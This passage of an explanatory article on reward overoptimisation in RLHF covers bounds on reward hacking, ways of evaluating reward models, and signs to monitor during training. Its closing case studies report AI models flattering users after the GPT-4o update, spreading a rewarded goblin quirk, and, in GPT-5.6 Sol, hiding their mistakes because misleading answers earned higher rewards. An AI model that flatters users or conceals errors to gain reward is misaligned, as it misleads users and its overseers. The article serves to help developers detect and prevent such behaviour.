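gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Maximising the proxy minus this penalty therefore raises a lower bound on the true improvement. The penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker. The guarantee also requires coverage, meaning that the reference policy must sometimes produce every output that the policy does. Otherwise χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

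For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on the choice of action alone can miss important changes. If a driving policy turns the wheel slightly too far once and leaves the road, its choices differ from the reference policy's at only one step, but every state after that is new. The distinction matters less for a chatbot, because the probability of a complete response already reflects every earlier choice.

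Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty produced less true reward than the reference policy. Penalties on states and actions gave better results than penalties on actions alone, and the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to the choice of strength than the KL penalty. The method estimates the divergence with a network trained to distinguish the learned policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, which adds another learned function that can be wrong. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who propose a chi-squared penalty for a method similar to DPO and support it mainly with theory.

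Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee. They consider every possible true reward with the assumed correlation and train the policy for the worst of them. In the same units, their limit is

gain in T ≥ r × (gain in P) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in P)²)

The square root contains a subtraction because some of the policy's movement went into raising the proxy, and only the rest can have gone into error. The limit again assumes that the policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

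In five simulated environments, their policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because they trained for the worst case. Their policies also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

### Pessimistic selection

The same limits can guide best-of-n sampling. Pessimism here means choosing the option with the best guaranteed result instead of the best estimated result. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n has χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is roughly n/2. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, and gives all gains in standard deviations.

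| Samples | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Guaranteed true gain (Liu, Sun and Zheng) | True gain if the error is independent and normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

Both guarantees are highest at around eight samples. With a correlation of 0.7, they would peak at only three or four samples, with a guaranteed gain of less than 0.4. This rule is very cautious, and if the error is ordinary noise, stopping at eight samples gives up much of the available improvement. The rule makes most sense when a bad response has serious consequences or when nobody can rate the selected responses.

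Developers can estimate r by having raters judge responses from the reference policy, with the same kind of ratings used to estimate the real share of a high score. Random mistakes by the raters lower the estimate of r and make the rule more cautious, but biases shared with the original labellers raise it, and the guarantee then fails. A small sample can also give an inaccurate estimate, so using the lower end of the confidence interval is safer.

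### An order for trying them

No experiment compares all these remedies on one task. The following order starts with remedies that need few resources and the least knowledge of the exploits.

1. Limit the distance first. Estimate r and use it to choose the number of samples or the strength of the penalty. For an agent, apply the penalty to states and actions. If people see no improvement where the guarantee promised one, r was too high or the policy has gone beyond what the reference policy does. If a safe limit leaves almost no improvement, the reward model itself needs work.
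2. Remove any exploit that keeps recurring. Use a separate head if a program can measure it, and edit the reward head if there are only examples. The remedy has failed if the exploit returns in other words or its opposite appears, such as answers that are too short or hedge every claim. It has gone too far if the reward model starts to misjudge pairs in which careful raters say the attribute deserves credit.
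3. If labels are scarce or noisy, try sparse factors, which need only one network. Keep a set of comparisons about rare but serious matters. A drop in accuracy on that set means the priors have suppressed something important.
4. If different reward models fall for different exploits, combine four or five, with different pretraining where possible. Use the minimum or subtract a multiple of the spread. The ensemble has failed when its members agree on responses that people reject. Changing how the scores are combined cannot fix that, so the next step is to collect new comparisons of those responses.

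## Testing candidates and watching the training run

Each of these remedies produces another candidate reward model, and training a full policy against every candidate would take too much compute. Developers can first eliminate most of them with tests that need less compute. They also have to monitor the training run itself, because no short test reproduces everything that a long run does.

### What accuracy leaves out

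The standard test is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. It takes little compute, and a reward model that does badly on it is rarely worth optimising. But accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation favours the responses that the reward model ranks highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 15 responses to a prompt perfectly but puts a sixteenth, the worst of all, in first place. It gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 sampling would pick the worst response.

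Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the policy that results. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model for the other nine. The researchers optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model with the same settings, then calculated what share of the possible gain the proxy had delivered:

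(gold score of the proxy's policy − starting gold score) / (gold score of the gold model's policy − starting gold score)

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. The PPO correlation leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

The same experiments suggest how to build a better test set. With a fixed labelling budget, adding responses to each prompt improved the prediction more than adding prompts. Test prompts should also resemble those used in training, since the correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO they contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the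 policy further up the ranking.

Surprisingly, taking the test responses from the policy itself did not reliably help. But the ten reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, so none had a particular advantage on one model's responses. Candidates trained on different kinds of response can have much larger advantages of this kind.

### Reward variance

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this distance largely determines how fast a policy learns. They measure it with the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

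average of (r(x, y) − r̄)², over responses y from the current policy

where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. The reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. It depends on the scale of the scores, so candidates need a common one before anyone compares them.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways, and two reward models score the answers as follows.

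| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 39% | 1% | | |
| True value | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.010 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.236 |

If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, reinforcement learning pushes that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With reward model 1, the two common answers score close to the average, and the answer whose score stands out is so rare that its push is also small. The strongest push is 0.010 with reward model 1 and 0.237 with reward model 2. Training against reward model 2 soon replaces A with B, which raises the average true value from 0.32 towards 0.8. Reward model 1 would eventually teach the policy to give C, the best answer,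 but training might end long before that.

The main theorem of Razin and colleagues makes this general. The time that the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts under the starting policy. This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. A small gradient at the start would not prove this by itself, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the policy's parameters cannot move far in a short time.

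A second theorem covers an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward. There is also one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but with which training improves the true reward quickly, because it scores one good response far above all the others. These are extreme constructions, but according to the paper, at nearly any level of accuracy some reward models work well for training and others work badly. The theorem does not apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

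To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true objective and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose pairs were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written both responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they measured accuracy on both kinds of pair. The last column averages the reward variance with the mean of the two accuracies.

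| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.64 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.66 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.63 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.56 |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.49 |
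| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 0.56 |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and 0.940 with the combined measure. It correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.283 for on-policy pairs and −0.507 for off-policy pairs. Even ArmoRM's original scores, with a variance of 0.256, improved the policy more slowly over the first couple of passes than one of its imperfect imitations did.

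The negative correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately flat and perfectly accurate, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary set of candidates and do not show that accuracy does harm. Measuring the gain after a single pass also favours fast learning. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall, and the more accurate models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy should therefore get more weight when the planned run is longer.

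### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance is an average over a particular policy's responses, so it changes when the policy does. Suppose a worked example and a formal proof are both good answers to a question, but one reward model gives a high score only to the worked example and another only to the proof. A policy that sometimes writes worked examples but never proofs can learn from the first reward model and gets almost no signal from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes proofs but never worked examples. Razin and colleagues use this construction in their third theorem to show that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

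Experiments with real models gave the same result. Several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies were trained against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate one.

The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. This high variance made the policies learn quickly and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but that did not lead to a higher true reward because the model was inaccurate.

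This can happen because independent error adds to the variance of the scores, just as real differences in quality do. A reward model's scores could vary widely because it detects differences in quality or because it strongly rewards bullet points. Developers should therefore use variance to reject candidates whose scores differ too little across the policy's responses, and choose among the rest by accuracy on those responses.

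### What benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks save developers the work of labelling, but the prompts and responses are not their own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers.

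In one test, 113 reward models were each used to choose among 16 responses to each prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results across the tasks.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against each of 17 of the reward models and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a comparable policy trained with DPO reached 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO one. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. These did significantly worse, even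 with some of the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Low reward variance might explain the failures, but the researchers did not test this.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went further and let people judge the trained policies. They used nine reward models to label responses from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained a policy on each model's labels with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

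The best policy gained 38 rating points over the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with the largest reward model in the test, which had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The original RewardBench score correlated negatively with the ratings among these reward models, which were all popular and mostly strong. Accuracy on a reward model's weakest category of prompts was more informative than its average accuracy, and using low category scores raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

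These figures are less certain than they look. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures before singling out accuracy, so its correlation is probably inflated, just as the score of a best-of-n winner is. DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than reinforcement learning does.

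Another approach is to score reward models by how much overoptimisation they allow. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fit curves to the proxy score and the true score in best-of-n sampling and define

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

with the square root of the KL divergence on the horizontal axis. If the proxy score follows d and the true score follows d − 0.25d², then between d = 0 and d = 2 the areas are 0.67 and 1.33, and γ is 0.5. A perfect proxy would have a γ of zero.

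For 14 reward models for mathematics, with correct answers as the true objective, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring it took over 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict γ. They compared 16 designs:

- Pairs that set a human solution against one from an unaligned version of GPT-4, as in the mathematics part of RewardBench, explained only about 3% of the variation in γ for one of the two policies. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking the mathematics.
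- With correct solutions rewritten by GPT-4o and wrong ones drawn from a variety of models, the figure rose to 82%.
- With three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, all from varied models, it reached 94%.

However, the designs that predicted γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, where another design explained over 83%. The difference came partly from the scoring rule. Requiring every correct solution to outscore every wrong one suited best-of-n, while averaging over all pairs suited PPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ is useful for checking a benchmark but is a poor target to design one around.

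The table collects the results. For the last row, the correlation is the square root of the share of variation explained.

| Test of the reward model | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| RewardBench accuracy | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| RewardBench 2 score | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 score | 17 | PPO | Little, once the score is decent |
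| Accuracy on human comparisons | 9 | DPO, judged by people | 0.77 |
| Varied solutions to each mathematics problem | 14 | PPO | About 0.91 |

A benchmark that works for one kind of task can mislead on another. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that its scores rise with best-of-n results in code and mathematics, but Kim and colleagues found a strong negative correlation on safety questions. The developer can use benchmarks to shortlist reward models, but should then test them with the policy and prompts of the planned run.

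### A pilot sweep

A small best-of-n experiment can test the shortlist before any reinforcement learning:

1. Take 200 prompts from the planned training set, covering every important kind of task, and sample 64 responses to each from the starting policy. Every candidate scores all of them.
2. Divide each candidate's scores by their standard deviation over the whole set, then compute the reward variance for each prompt. A candidate that mainly gives higher scores to some prompts than to others has a low variance within each prompt, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Drop candidates that are nearly flat on many prompts.
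3. For each candidate, find the top-scoring response among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64.
4. Have people rate these responses without knowing which candidate or sample size selected them. The raters should not have supplied the training labels. A stronger model can do part of the work if its ratings agree with careful human ones on a sample.
5. Plot the average proxy score and the average rating against the KL divergence, which is 0, 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats for the four sample sizes. Make a separate plot for each kind of task.

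Two candidates need at most 1,400 ratings because they share one starting response per prompt. The table shows an invented result, with gains measured in standard deviations.

| Samples | Proxy gain, both candidates | True gain, candidate A | True gain, candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With four samples, candidate B looks slightly better, but this lead could easily be chance, because with 200 prompts the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.1. The difference of 0.6 at 64 samples is too large to be chance. By then candidate B has passed its peak, and a developer who stopped the test at four samples might have chosen it for a run that goes much further.

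Frick and colleagues used the same kind of curve, with up to 32 samples and automatic checks of correctness. They recorded both its highest and final points, because a gap between the two indicates overoptimisation. Many reward models had such a gap on coding problems.

The sweep uses only the order of the scores, so an accurate but flat reward model passes it easily, which is why step 2 is necessary. It also stops at about 3 nats, while reinforcement learning often goes much further. The two or three best candidates should therefore each get a short reinforcement learning run, with several saved checkpoints that people rate in the same way. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of steps shows which reward model improves the policy faster, and comparing them at equal KL divergence from the reference policy shows which one produces more real improvement.

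### Warning signs during the run

Proxy reward is expected to rise during training whether or not the policy is getting better. A widening gap between proxy reward and true reward isn't a reliable warning either, because ordinary noise also widens it. But if noise is the only cause, each additional point of proxy reward still adds the same amount of true reward, so a fall in that amount is the warning sign. In this invented run, people rate the responses to a fixed set of prompts every 200 steps.

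| Step | Proxy gain so far | True gain so far | True gain per point of proxy since the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 2.9 | 1.0 | −0.20 |

The gap grows at every check, but the run is healthy until step 400. With 200 prompts, the drop at step 600 might be chance, so it makes sense to collect ratings on more prompts and read some of the responses. By step 800 the policy has probably passed its peak, and the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint.

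Human ratings are slow, so developers also need signs that a program can track at every step. Lambert lists verbose, sycophantic and rigid answers as typical results of too much RLHF. Wang and colleagues add growing politeness and formatting that exploits the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A program can easily count each of these habits once somebody has thought to look for it.

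| Sign | What to track | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing length | Median length for each kind of task | Have people compare long answers with shortened versions |
| Flattery | How often the policy accepts a false claim by the user | Ask the same question with the opposite opinion |
| Repeated phrases | Words and openings that are becoming much more common | Score matched responses with and without them |
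| A sudden jump in reward | The whole distribution of scores, not only the average | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| Distance without benefit | KL divergence per point of true gain | Compare with the previous checkpoint |
| Disagreement between scorers | Gap to a reward model that training does not use | Have people judge the responses with the largest gap |

If possible, a length limit or a flattery test should not be part of the reward. Once the policy trains on such a check, the check becomes another proxy and is much less useful as a warning.

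Overall quality can improve while one kind of failure gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robot policies trained against a visual reward model succeeded more often, but a particular failure also became more common. The usual check for a decline in the overall true score would have missed this. Developers therefore need to count serious failures separately and set a limit for each before training starts.

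A policy's internal representations may eventually help people find exploits that nobody listed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared these representations for eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, and found clear differences between the groups. Sixteen examples are too few to establish how often a detector based on these differences would miss an exploit or raise a false alarm. For now, the most reliable way to find an unlisted exploit is for people to regularly read both a random sample of responses and the ones with the highest scores.

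### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users went through several kinds of test before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these tests and explains why they didn't stop the update.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the extra reward signal from users' clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

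Changes that show no problem when tested one at a time can together reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the comparison 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer still wins by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training pushes the policy towards it.

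OpenAI then tested the combined model in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that agreed too readily with ordinary ones.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
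- **Expert testers** spent time talking to it. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly part of what they were testing for.

OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

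The user trial was the test most likely to reassure, but it was also the least independent. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the new reward signal came from. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a policy trained on their clicks will flatter them and then do well in the trial. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard, and they noticed that something was off.

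In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed a focus on short-term feedback. A click records how a user feels about one answer, but users may not find out for weeks that a chatbot's encouragement was bad advice.

OpenAI says it has since been adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. The account does not show how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so it cannot prove that the clicks were the main cause. It is still strong evidence that a developer should test the combined reward and include at least one test that does not depend on the signal used in training.

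### Goblins in 2026

A year later, it emerged that OpenAI's models had been mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often since GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced the habit to the training of "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that one reward signal scored answers with these creatures higher than otherwise similar answers without them.

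The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses. Counting mentions separately for each personality would have made this pattern obvious, whereas averaging over all responses would have diluted it. Comparing matched answers with and without the suspicious word would then have pointed to the reward signal.

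The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. OpenAI says later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its use of the word "goblin" increased again even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

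Goblins are harmless and easy to count, yet the habit lasted through several models, and a habit of hiding mistakes is much harder to notice. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that OpenAI found such a habit in GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, almost six weeks after the training run ended, and concluded that misleading answers had earned higher rewards. Developers should therefore keep samples of responses from every stage of training, so they can look for a newly discovered exploit in earlier checkpoints and remove affected responses before training the next model.
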